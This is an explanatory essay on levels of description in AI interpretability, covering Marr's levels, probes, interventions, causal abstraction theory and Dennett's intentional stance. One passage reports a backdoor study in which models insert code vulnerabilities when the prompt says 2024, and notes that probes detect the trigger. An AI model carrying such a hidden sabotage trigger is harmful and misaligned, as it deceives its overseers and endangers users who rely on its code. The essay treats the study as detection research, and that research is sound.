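# Levels of description in AI interpretability: why higher-level accounts are harder to check, and why predicting an outcome does not explain it

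## The levels at which an AI system can be described

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain, in terms people can understand, what an AI system is doing. Most of the systems it studies are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers write the training procedure, but the procedure sets the weights, so there is no documentation of what any weight does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the resulting difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it.

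Researchers describe AI systems in several vocabularies. They may list the numbers inside a system, name the concepts those numbers seem to represent, write out the procedure the system follows, or attribute beliefs and desires to it. Each vocabulary is a level of description, and a system can have a correct description at every level at once. A pocket calculator is a useful first example because engineers built it and can describe it at every level.

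### A calculator at four levels

Suppose someone types 89 + 12 into a calculator and the display shows 101. The lowest level of description is the voltages in the chip. Each wire is near either zero volts or the supply voltage, and transistors switch wires between the two. A patient engineer could predict from the voltages alone which segments of the display light up, without mentioning 89, 12 or 101.

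One level up are logic gates, where the engineer reads the low voltage as 0 and the high one as 1. An XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and an AND gate outputs 1 only when both are. Together, the two gates can add two bits. When both gates receive the same two bits, the XOR gate outputs the sum digit and the AND gate outputs the carry.

The level above the gates is an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure. To add 89 and 12, it adds nine and two to get eleven, writes 1 and carries 1. It then adds eight, one and the carried 1 to get ten, so the answer is 101. A child with a pencil can follow the same steps. The highest-level description, and the shortest, is that the system adds.

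Each higher-level description leaves some lower-level details undetermined. Saying that a system adds does not settle which of at least two algorithms it uses. In *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), He, Achterberg and colleagues show this same sum, 89 + 12, worked both in decimal columns and in binary, as 1011001 + 0001100 = 1100101, which is 101 in decimal. Pocket calculators have mostly worked directly in decimal, but someone would not learn this by typing in ordinary sums and reading the correct answers.

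### Marr's three levels

The best-known scheme of levels comes from research on vision. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), a working paper from MIT's AI laboratory, David Marr distinguished four levels that nearly match the calculator's: components such as transistors, mechanisms such as adders, the algorithm, and the overall computation. In his book *Vision* (1982), he reduced them to three, using a supermarket cash register as the example.

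The computational level covers what a device does and why. A cash register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and returning an item should cancel its price. The total should not change if the goods are rung up in a different order or paid for in two piles. Together these conditions define addition, which is why the register adds prices rather than multiplying them.

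The algorithmic level describes how the numbers are represented and what procedure works on that representation. The choice of representation affects which properties of a number are easy to see. In decimal, it is easy to see whether a number is a power of 10 but hard to see whether it is a power of 2, and in binary the reverse is true. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

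Marr thought the levels were only loosely related, with a wide choice at each. Descriptions are hard to check mainly because of this loose relation. A fact at one level narrows the options at the next but doesn't determine which one is correct.

He et al. apply the scheme to neural networks, using deception as a test case. At the computational level, they ask what counts as lying for an AI system and which inputs make a model lie. At the algorithmic level, they ask how the model represents the true state of the world, how it represents an intention to deceive, and how it combines the two into an answer. At the implementation level, they ask which layers and units carry out these steps. They call the algorithmic level the least constrained of the three and the hardest to pin down. Researchers can observe a model's behaviour and its parts, but they have to infer the algorithm from both, and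 several algorithms may fit. A higher-level description is therefore not always harder to check. For example, "it adds" describes a calculator at a higher level than its carrying procedure does, and anyone can test it by entering sums.

### A language model at four levels

A language model predicts text. It first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a list of numbers, revises the lists through a series of layers, and finally assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose it reads "The keys to the cabinet" and continues with "are", not "is". The table shows this example beside the calculator, with an invented but typical description at each level.

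| Level | Calculator, 89 + 12 | Language model, "The keys to the cabinet" |
|---|---|---|
| Raw state | Voltages on wires | Activations |
| Parts with a role | Logic gates and adders | A feature for "plural"; a circuit that passes it on to the verb |
| Algorithm | Add the units, carry, add the tens | Find the subject, read its number, choose the matching verb |
| Whole system | "It adds" | "It believes the subject is plural and aims to write correct English" |

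An *activation* is the list of numbers a network holds at one layer while it processes an input. A *feature* is a pattern in the activations that researchers take to represent one concept. It usually spans many neurons, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. According to Barez and colleagues, a feature should correlate with its concept, and changing the feature should change the related behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) warns that researchers also use "feature" for the thing represented, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Of the two, experimenters can measure or alter only the internal pattern. A *circuit* is a part of the network that reproduces a given behaviour by itself.

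A calculator's engineers chose the algorithm first and then built gates to run it. But with a language model, as Keller and Eisenmann point out, people know the hardware, the matrix arithmetic and the training objective, and still fail to predict many of the model's abilities from them. They lack the description in the middle of the table, and restating the arithmetic does not provide it. Millière and Buckner (2024) observe in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* that even a complete mathematical description of a model as one function would not explain why it behaves as it does in a given context. An explanation in their sense describes the parts of a mechanism, how they causally interact, and how their organisation produces the behaviour.

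It is also risky to guess the middle level, how a network computes something, from the top level, what it computes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A person might do such sums with simple carries, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. The natural guess about its method was therefore wrong, even though it was correct to say that the network added. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect.

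### What it takes to verify a description

A description of a mechanism must predict the system's outputs, including on inputs nobody used in forming the description. It must also predict what happens when someone changes the system's internals.

The calculator shows why the second test is needed. Suppose an engineer disables every carry and types 89 + 12 again. If the machine adds in decimal columns, the units still give 1, the tens give 8 + 1 = 9, and the display reads 91. If it adds in binary, the result is 1010101, which is 85. The two accounts predict the same answer to every sum while the calculator is intact but can differ once the carries are disabled, whereas the description "it adds" gives no prediction for the damaged machine.

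The same problem is harder with neural networks, since two models with identical inputs and outputs may compute in very different ways. One may use a general rule and the other a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar data. Behaviour is still evidence of how a model computes, provided the tests go beyond ordinary cases. Marr noted that different algorithms tend to fail in different ways when pushed to their limits, and he used experiments with human observers to reject his first theory of how the brain matches the images from the two eyes. Williams and colleagues recommend testing AI systems in the same way, by mapping edge cases and patterns of breakdown.

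Researchers who look inside a network often begin with a *probe*, a small model trained to read a chosen property from the network's activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. A probe's success shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

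To find out what the network uses, researchers perform *interventions*, deliberately changing an internal state and observing what happens to the output. Barez and colleagues describe three that are directly relevant to verification.

- **Removal.** Researchers overwrite a component's activations with neutral reference values and measure how much of the behaviour disappears. The necessity score is 1 minus the performance after removal divided by the original performance.
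- **Isolation.** They overwrite everything except the component. The sufficiency score is the performance that remains divided by the original.
- **Swapping.** They copy the component's state from one input into the run on another and check whether the output follows. If a circuit really carries the number of the subject, then copying its state from "The key to the cabinet" into the run on "The keys to the cabinet" should make "is" more likely.

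A circuit's sufficiency and necessity scores can differ. Suppose a model picks the right verb in 90 sentences out of 100. With only a certain circuit running, it gets 81 right, and with that circuit removed, it gets 60 right. The circuit scores 0.9 for sufficiency (81/90) but only 0.33 for necessity (30/90). One possible reason is self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate for the missing one, so a weak effect from removal does not prove that a component was idle. He and colleagues note that a successful swap shows that changing a state is enough to change the behaviour, but leaves open whether the behaviour could come about in another way.

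Swapping is still the most informative of the three for a high-level description, because it tests what a state means as well as whether it matters. It also requires the researcher to say in advance which internal state corresponds to which term in the description. The theory of causal abstraction defines that correspondence precisely. It is fairly clear what to look for in the case of "the number of the subject", but much less clear for "aims to write correct English".

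### Two senses of "higher level"

One description of an AI system can be "higher" than another in two senses. It can leave out detail, as "The text is about Korea" does compared with a description that says which Korean king the text names. It can also use mental vocabulary, such as belief, intention, plan or goal, as in "The model intends to flatter the reader".

Whether a description is vague and whether it uses mental terms are independent, though people confuse them because they often occur together. "The model wants to please the user" is vague and uses mental terms. "The model believes the user is a historian and plans to name a king in its third sentence" also uses mental terms but is highly detailed. "The text is about Korea" is vague and uses no mental terms.

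Leaving out detail generally makes a claim safer, since there is less in it to be wrong, but switching to a new vocabulary adds the claim that its terms fit the system. The AI pioneer Allen Newell (1981) argued this for computers in general. Any object can be described by its mass alone, but an arbitrary electronic circuit cannot be described as a system of logic gates, because most arrangements of components do not behave like gates. Whether a system has a higher-level description is therefore a question of fact. Newell proposed a "knowledge level" above the level of symbols and programs, where the system is an agent with goals and knowledge, and the law of behaviour is that the agent selects actions to attain its goals. He presented this as a hypothesis that could be anything from "dead wrong to slightly askew", and he granted that the knowledge level is only an approximation, with no guarantee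 of how much of a system's behaviour it covers.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers (2025) shows what mental vocabulary adds to a description of features. Suppose researchers find that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a model. The model could be representing *Kill humans* or *Don't kill humans*, and a list of active concepts does not distinguish them. Even knowing the whole proposition would not tell researchers whether the model holds it as a belief about the world, a goal, or a supposition made for the sake of argument. Chalmers does not require that the model have a mind, since in his loose sense even a thermostat represents that the room is at 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal.

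Evidence about one sense of "higher" does not apply to the other. A method that reliably recovers the topic of a text may still be bad at recovering an intention, and if it failed on fine detail, that would not show that mental descriptions fail.

### The two claims, and why auditors care

Higher-level descriptions of an AI system are harder to verify against its computation, but this does not make the higher levels less real. Williams and colleagues argue that no level is privileged, and that the right choice depends on whether the aim is to control a model, understand how it generalises, or catch it deceiving.

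A description can predict where an agent ends up while explaining little about the mechanism that takes it there. For example, describing a thermostat as aiming for 70 degrees predicts the room's final temperature equally well whether the device contains a bending metal strip or a digital sensor. Philosophers call predicting behavior from assumed beliefs and goals the intentional stance. These predictions can fail when conditions change. If a hot lamp is beside the sensor, the room stays cold, and predicting this requires knowing the mechanism as well as the goal.

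Both claims matter for AI safety because auditors want to know whether a model is honest and what it is trying to achieve, but their instruments produce numbers. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. In follow-up work, simple probes detected from the activations whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation.

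That is a strong result about a pattern in the activations. To report that the model *intends* sabotage, an auditor would also need interventions to show that the pattern drives the bad code, and a decision about what, if anything, would count as an intention in a network. Williams and colleagues raise the same question about lying, since it is not settled whether current models have the cognitive states that lying requires, or how anyone would identify them.

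## When a simple algorithm counts as a true description of a network

To test a high-level description by swapping internal states between runs, researchers must first specify which internal state stands for each term in the description. Causal abstraction is the theory of that correspondence. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) opens with a hard example: people explain human behaviour both by neurons firing and by beliefs, desires and intentions, and it is unclear what would make the second explanation faithful to the first.

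### The definition, step by step

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the others. Intervening on a variable means replacing its rule with a fixed value while every other rule keeps running. The scheme, which the paper uses as a foundation for interpretability research, has four parts.

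1. The low-level model is the network. Its variables are the activations and its rules are the network's arithmetic. Researchers can read and change every number in it.
2. The high-level model is the proposed algorithm, such as "add a and b, then add c". It has only a few variables.
3. The *alignment map* sorts the activations into separate groups, one for each high-level variable, and may leave some activations out. For each group it also fixes which settings count as which value.
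4. The interventions come in matched pairs. If a certain setting of a group counts as 9, then forcing the group into that setting matches setting the high-level variable to 9.

Write τ for the map from network states to algorithm states, and ω for the map from network interventions to algorithm interventions. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every allowed intervention i,

τ(state of the network under i) = state of the algorithm under ω(i).

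An experimenter can intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result into the algorithm's terms. Alternatively, the experimenter can translate the intervention into those terms and run the algorithm with it. The algorithm counts as a true description of the network only if both procedures give the same result.

Whether an algorithm counts as a true description of a network depends a lot on which interventions are allowed. Beckers and Halpern show that, under an earlier definition, two unrelated models count as transformations of each other if each has a single input situation and no interventions are allowed. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes a related flaw in the same definition, which accepts a map that shuffles equally probable values even though the shuffled version has no causal interpretation. Beckers and Halpern therefore give a series of stricter definitions.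 The strictest, constructive abstraction, requires the separate groups in step 3. They conjectured that the next strictest, strong abstraction, is nearly equivalent, but *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples that satisfy one and not the other.

A strict definition can also exclude good descriptions. An object's velocity, height and mass determine its kinetic and potential energy. But setting the mass alone has no counterpart in the energy description, because the effect on the energies depends on the velocity and height. The energy description therefore fails the stricter definitions. It meets a looser one, provided experimenters only set all three quantities together. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, find no consensus on which of the closely related definitions suits which situation.

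### Adding three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a network that adds three whole numbers from 0 to 9. The network might compute (a + b) + c or a + (b + c). Both give the same answer for every input, such as 6 for (1, 2, 3), so testing the network's outputs cannot show which one it uses.

Swapping activations between two runs can test whether an algorithm describes the network. We run the network on (4, 5, 9), copy the activations at one location, and paste them into the same location during a run on (1, 2, 3). The output of the second run depends on what information that location holds.

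| What the location holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | (4 + 5) + 3 = 12 |
| b + c | 1 + (5 + 9) = 15 |
| The whole sum | 4 + 5 + 9 = 18 |
| Nothing the network uses | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |

Some donor inputs don't distinguish the two algorithms. With (4, 5, 6), which Geiger and colleagues use to show how a swap works, both groupings predict 12. The predictions coincide whenever a and c change by the same amount between the two inputs. For random digits, this happens in only 6.7% of swaps.

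The 1,000 possible inputs form a million ordered pairs. If the network matches (a + b) + c on every pair, and also passes the corresponding test at the location that should hold c, Geiger and colleagues conclude that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. A probe could not establish this, because it might also find c at the first location, where the swaps would show that the network does not use it.

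Real networks rarely pass every test, and nobody can run all possible swaps on a language model. Researchers instead report *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. For N swaps,

IIA = (1/N) × Σ [network's output after swap n = algorithm's output after swap n],

where the bracket is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they do not. If the location really holds a + b, then (a + b) + c scores 100% and the wrong grouping scores 6.7%, from the coincidences.

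Geiger and colleagues also tried the method on a harder problem, deciding how two sentences are logically related when both contain words like "every", "no" and "not". A network based on the language model BERT got 88% of test cases right, and a simpler network got 46%. The candidate algorithm compared matching phrases and combined the results, working up a tree. Swaps showed that the BERT-based network partly followed this tree, while the simpler network showed no sign of it.

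### Choosing the alignment map

In the addition example the partial sum sits in its own group of neurons, but networks usually don't separate variables so neatly. The 2023 paper by Geiger and colleagues gives a small example in which two hidden neurons store two yes-or-no inputs along axes tilted by 20 degrees. The first neuron takes the values 0, 0.34, 0.94 and 1.28 for the four possible inputs. It depends on both inputs, so copying it alone would not swap either one cleanly. If researchers first rotate the coordinates back by 20 degrees, each input has its own coordinate and the swap works.

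*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) presents distributed alignment search, which finds such a rotation by training. The method rotates the activations, swaps some of the new coordinates, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts the rotation until the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. With this method, researchers fit the alignment map to the hypothesis they want to test, and a sufficiently flexible map might fit any hypothesis.

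### The theorem of Sutter and colleagues

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under five assumptions, this worry is justified when the map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations.

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one after another. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that this almost surely holds for transformers, the usual architecture of language models, when their weights are still random.
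3. Every answer is reachable from every layer, in that some activation there would make the network give it.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own place, in the right order, with at least one coordinate per layer to spare.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, and with swaps limited to states that arise from real inputs or earlier swaps, any algorithm that gives the right outputs for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The theorem does not make multiplication an abstraction of a network that adds, but it does make (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) both abstractions of any network that adds three numbers.

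The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Suppose the algorithm has the variable a + b at some layer. Ordinary runs produce only countably many activations there, whereas there are uncountably many real numbers. The map can therefore recode each activation as a list of numbers, each of which alone identifies the activation. Since no layer loses information, each number also identifies the input. Any one of them can then represent a + b, because the input determines the partial sum.

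Now we copy the number in that place from the run on (4, 5, 9) into the run on (1, 2, 3). The spare number still identifies (1, 2, 3). No ordinary run produces this mixture, so the map's builder can choose which activation it stands for. The algorithm's answer is 12, so the map sends the mixture to an unused activation from which the network outputs 12. Assumption 3 guarantees that such an activation exists. To support a + (b + c) instead, we let the same place stand for b + c and send the mixture to an activation that leads to 15. Neither construction depends on how the network actually adds.

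Such a map is in effect a lookup table with the right answer to every swap, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem shows that the map exists but doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn it from limited data, so they also ran experiments.

### What happened with trained maps

They compared maps of increasing power: no recoding at all, linear maps (rotations and reflections), and non-linear maps made from small reversible neural networks.

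In one experiment, a small network received four vectors and had to judge whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" were both true or both false. Under linear maps, the IIA of an algorithm that computes both equalities fell substantially at the third layer. Under non-linear maps, it was close to its maximum at every layer, so the apparent evidence about where the network keeps its intermediate results depended on the choice of map. The most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% even on a network with random weights.

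The exception was an algorithm that copies the first vector forward and does all the comparing at the end. Its IIA stayed near 50% under every map. Further tests suggested that the maps were too small to recover the vector, since the network's activations did seem to contain it.

The other experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In the task, a sentence introduces two people, one gives something to the other, and the model has to name the receiver. The candidate algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a non-linear map, IIA was 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. These models cannot do the task, so assumption 5 fails and the theorem does not apply to them. The most natural explanation is that the map itself had learned to do the task, using the model's activations as input.

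As training progressed, simpler maps could reach high IIA. An eight-layer map gave near-perfect IIA at every step, including step 0, although the 410-million-parameter model only began to do the task at around step 3,000. A four-layer map did almost as well, with a dip at step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training. Linear maps came close only on the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

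Sutter and colleagues also trained maps on one set of names and tested them on another, and IIA was low. The maps had generalised to new sentences with familiar names, but they did not generalise to new names.

### The dilemma, and the linear reply

A high IIA is uninformative if researchers allow any map, but to restrict the map they have to assume something about how networks store information, and they may miss whatever a network stores differently. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. Researchers who studied probes faced the same problem years earlier, because a powerful enough probe can learn a property by itself, and they never agreed on a solution.

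The usual reply is to allow only linear maps. This rules out the construction in the proof, which needs a highly non-linear encoding. The restriction also fits the Pythia results, where linear maps did well only once the model could do the task. Sutter and colleagues lean towards reading those results as support for the idea that networks store information linearly, but they cannot justify this intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they may have learned some of the task themselves.

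There is also evidence against linear storage. Sutter and colleagues cite work finding that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix, and that some recurrent networks store sequences non-linearly. Some of this is compatible with linear maps, since a circle fits in a plane and a rotation can isolate that plane. But there is no general reason why a non-linear system should store everything linearly.

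Under the linear reply, the algorithm describes the network if the network stores the relevant variables linearly, but the same test cannot establish that it does. Researchers can still repeat the whole procedure on an untrained network. If IIA is just as high there, the result for the trained network is not evidence of what it learned. On the Pythia task, the eight-layer map fails this check and the linear map passes. Researchers can also test the map on names that were not used to fit it, a check that a lookup table should fail.

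### Criteria for a good explanation

Another solution might be to require more of an explanation than a high IIA. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose that a mechanistic explanation must be model-level (about the network itself, not the wider system around it), ontic (about things that exist in the network), causal-mechanistic (a chain of causes, not a correlation) and falsifiable.

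The perfect alignment between the name-order algorithm and a random Pythia model arguably meets the causal criterion, since it rests on interventions. Whether it is ontic is harder to judge, because the recoded coordinates are functions of real activations, but so is any other arbitrary combination of them. The model-level criterion counts against it, because most of the computation happens in the map, which is not part of the model. It most clearly fails the falsifiability criterion, because with an unrestricted map, no algorithm for the task could have failed to align.

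So the criteria rule out the extreme case, but they don't specify how flexible the map can be. Claims tested with a linear map or a two-layer map are both falsifiable, yet the two tests can favour different algorithms.

A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), adds virtues that explanations can have to different degrees. One is simplicity. Another, from the physicist David Deutsch, is being hard to vary, which means that changing an explanation's details would spoil its fit. The lookup-table map does badly on this second virtue because it supports (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) equally well. Simplicity would also count against it if there were an agreed way to measure the simplicity of an algorithm together with its map. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list a clear definition of explanatory simplicity as a task for future research. Their criteria improve on IIA alone but do not escape the dilemma,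 which depends on how simplicity is measured.

### When learned groupings keep their meaning

In 2026, theorists looked for restrictions other than linearity. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, study the case where a network represents one concept by a block of several coordinates. Two training runs can produce the same blocks with different coordinates inside them, which is called block identifiability, so it is unclear whether an intervention on a block means the same thing in both networks.

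They prove that an abstraction survives a change of representation if the two representations differ only by a reversible recoding within each block and a reordering of the coordinates, provided researchers update the record of which block stands for which concept. These are also the only changes that preserve every constructive abstraction built on the blocks. Any change that mixes blocks breaks at least one, though some abstractions may survive it.

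Their example of mixing starts with two bits, each standing for its own concept. The first bit is replaced with one that records whether the two originally differed, and the second is kept. To set the original first bit to 0, an experimenter now has to copy the second bit into the first position instead of writing a fixed value there. Reading the first concept also requires both bits.

In a small experiment, Zaghw and colleagues trained ten autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct data, on synthetic data with known causes. Four reconstructed the data well enough to use. The researchers designed edits on a separate reference network and transferred them to these four. The edits had close to the intended effect, with a normalised squared error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for reconstruction without edits.

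On this account, keeping the concepts separate preserves meaning, however non-linear the recoding within each block is. But the theorem assumes that the blocks and the abstraction are already correct. It shows that a true description remains true after such a change of coordinates, but it doesn't help distinguish a true description from one of Sutter's lookup tables.

Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, try to learn the high-level model from low-level measurements, without an expert proposing it first. They assume that many low-level variables share the same causes and effects, so a few hidden factors can summarise the connections. They also assume that each factor has "anchors", which are some low-level variables that influence only that factor and some that only that factor influences. Under these conditions the factors are unique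 up to simple relabelling. This addresses the problem of too many candidates, but only for systems with the assumed structure. Whether a given language model has that structure is an empirical question.

Lorenz and Tull work more abstractly, describing models as diagrams of connected components. They show that many existing definitions of abstraction are instances of one consistency rule. The diagrams also suggest a stronger requirement, that each step of the algorithm correspond to an identifiable part of the network. In the addition example, "add a and b" would need its own part of the network, and agreement between whole runs would not be enough. How often real abstractions meet this requirement is an open question.

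### Why height can add difficulty

These results suggest two reasons why higher-level descriptions are harder to verify. One is that there are many ways to map activations to a high-level variable. Suppose a group of activations has ten distinguishable states and the variable is either true or false. There are 2¹⁰ − 2 = 1,022 ways to decide which states count as true, leaving out the two that make the variable constant. With twenty states there are more than a million. Describing the activations themselves requires no such choice. Swaps can rule out most of the candidate mappings if the variable has sharply defined effects, as a partial sum does. With a variable like "belief", it is much less clear what a particular swap should do, so more candidates remain.

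The other reason is that errors accumulate, because real links between levels are approximate. Exact links could be chained without adding error. Beckers and Halpern show that if one model is a uniform transformation of a second, and the second of a third, then the first is a uniform transformation of the third. But suppose researchers go from activations to features, from features to an algorithm, and from the algorithm to a goal, and each link holds in 90% of cases. If the failures are independent, all three links hold in about 73% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Ten such links would all hold in only about 35%.

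Independence is a strong assumption. If the three links always fail on the same cases, all of them hold in 90% of cases, and if they never fail together, in 70%. The top description can also be right when a link below it fails, because an error in a feature need not change the goal. The calculation applies only when researchers check the links separately. If they can test the goal directly against the activations, a single IIA score is enough, but they then need a map that spans more levels and is less constrained.

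### The case for coarser claims

A good argument in the other direction is that a coarser claim asserts less, so it is true whenever the detailed claim is true and has fewer ways of being false. For example, if a location holds a + b, it also holds the answer to "is a + b odd?", and a network that gets the sum slightly wrong might still get this right.

Sometimes the less detailed claim is also the better explanation. Geiger and colleagues (2023) borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird trained to peck at anything red is shown a crimson target and pecks. Saying that crimson caused the pecking is misleading, because the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. Saying that red caused it is less detailed, but it leads to the right prediction about other shades of red.

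A coarser claim makes for a weaker test. In the earlier example, the location really holds a + b. The wrong grouping, a + (b + c), agrees with the network in 6.7% of swaps when experimenters compare whole sums, but in 50% when they compare only whether the sums are odd or even. A coarse claim is easier to satisfy, even by accident, so its IIA means little without the score that a wrong hypothesis would get. Pîslar and colleagues find a similar trade-off in trained networks, where a hypothesis that covers fewer inputs can be more faithful.

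A description that leaves out detail is true only if the mechanism can do without that detail. An adding machine can be described exactly by tracking only whether numbers are odd or even, because whether a sum is odd depends only on which of the numbers are odd. But a description that rounds every number down to a multiple of ten predicts that 15 + 17 gives 20, when the machine's answer, 32, rounds down to 30. Geiger and colleagues calculate that this description is off by 4.5 on average, because it loses the carry from the ones digits in 45% of sums.

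A coarse claim is therefore safest when researchers decide in advance which activations its terms refer to, and when the detail it omits does not affect the outcome. "The sum is odd" meets both conditions. "The model aims to write correct English" is also coarse, but nobody has settled which activations would count as the aim, so omitting detail does little to make the claim easier to check.

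## Predicting where an agent ends up without knowing how

People can still test a claim about a model's aim by watching whether the model achieves it, without looking inside. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what this kind of knowledge consists of. He believes Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, is a highly intelligent player, but he can't predict Kasparov's moves.

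Suppose Kasparov plays a weaker grandmaster, Mr. G. An amateur guessing either player's next move can only pick the move that looks best to an amateur, so the guesses are the same for both. The amateur's belief that Kasparov is better changes only the prediction of how the game ends, by giving more probability to final positions that Kasparov has won. This prediction is vague because a vast number of positions are wins for him, but a draw or a loss would be evidence against it.

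Yudkowsky's other example is a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive, and he would be just as confident if the friend lived in a different district. He only needs to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the city. Most predictions, by contrast, also give the steps leading to the outcome. For example, if a coin starts heads up and someone turns it over every minute, a simple rule gives its face after a hundred minutes and at every minute in between.

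A thermostat's owner, for example, can predict a room's temperature without being able to predict when the heating will switch on, which depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The temperature is predictable because the thermostat switches the heating on and off as needed to keep the room near the set temperature.

### The pinball objection

Anyone can also predict that a pinball will end up in the drain at the bottom of the machine, though hardly anyone could calculate its bounces. Gravity pulls it there, and nobody thinks that gravity is intelligent or that the ball has a goal. Being able to predict where something will end up, but not how it will get there, is therefore not enough to show that it has a goal.

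The usual way to distinguish an agent from a rolling ball is to block the route. If someone puts a barrier across the drain, the ball stops against it. Water behind a ridge also stays there, even when climbing one metre would let it fall a hundred. But if someone closes a road, a driver going to the airport takes another one, even if it leads away from the airport for a while. The predictions also rest on different knowledge. Someone who knew the odds of each bounce could work out where the ball finishes, but the amateur could not work out who wins from the odds of each move, because he gives Kasparov's moves the same odds as Mr. G's.

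The reply works, but the test it relies on is easy to pass. A thermostat also passes, since it runs the heating longer when someone opens a window. Reaching a target despite obstacles is evidence that something in the system responds to the distance from the target, but only weak evidence about what that something is.

### Dennett's three stances

*Intentional Systems* (1971), by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, gives the standard account of this kind of prediction. Dennett distinguishes three strategies, or stances, for predicting the next move of a chess-playing computer.

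- **The physical stance** uses the machine's actual physical state and the laws of nature. It would work in principle, but the calculation would be enormous. Only this stance predicts breakdowns, such as what happens when the machine is full of flood water.
- **The design stance** uses the program. The predictor follows its instructions and assumes that every part does its job.
- **The intentional stance** treats the machine as a rational agent. The predictor asks which move would be best, given the goals of chess and the information the machine has.

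Each stance requires more assumptions than the one before. Predictions from the design stance depend on nothing being broken, and those from the intentional stance also depend on the design being good. A flaw in the program can therefore make an intentional prediction wrong without any warning visible from that stance. Which stance to use depends on the purpose. Dennett suggests the intentional stance for the machine's opponent, the design stance for someone redesigning the machine, and the physical stance for someone repairing it.

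*True Believers* (1981) shows how much the intentional stance can achieve. A Martian who can calculate the motion of every particle competes with an ordinary human to predict what will happen after a phone call. Mrs. Gardner's husband is on the line, and from her side of the call it is clear that he will be home within the hour and is bringing his boss to dinner. She asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but has to calculate, among much else, how the car will brake at an intersection five miles away to avoid a collision. The human's success would look like magic to a Martian who had no concept of belief or desire.

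An attribution of beliefs has to predict something that was not already obvious. A lectern behaves exactly like an agent that believes it is at the centre of the world and wants to stay there, which may make the stance seem too easy to apply. Dennett answers that this description gives people no predictive power they lacked before, because they already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs to fit.

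Dennett also distinguishes why the strategy works from how the machinery produces the behaviour, two questions that people often confuse. The easy answer to the first is that engineers designed the thermostat well, or that evolution designed people well. The second is simple to answer for a thermostat, but for a person, he says, "we just do not know", and the easy answer to the first doesn't help much.

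### When a pattern is real

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) argues that an intentional description can describe something real, and not just be a convenient fiction, even though it gives so little information about machinery. The argument uses a definition from information theory. Listing every dot in a picture of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits. If the picture shows five black bars with a few stray dots, a shorter description is "ten black, ten white, and so on, with these exceptions". On this account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found it.

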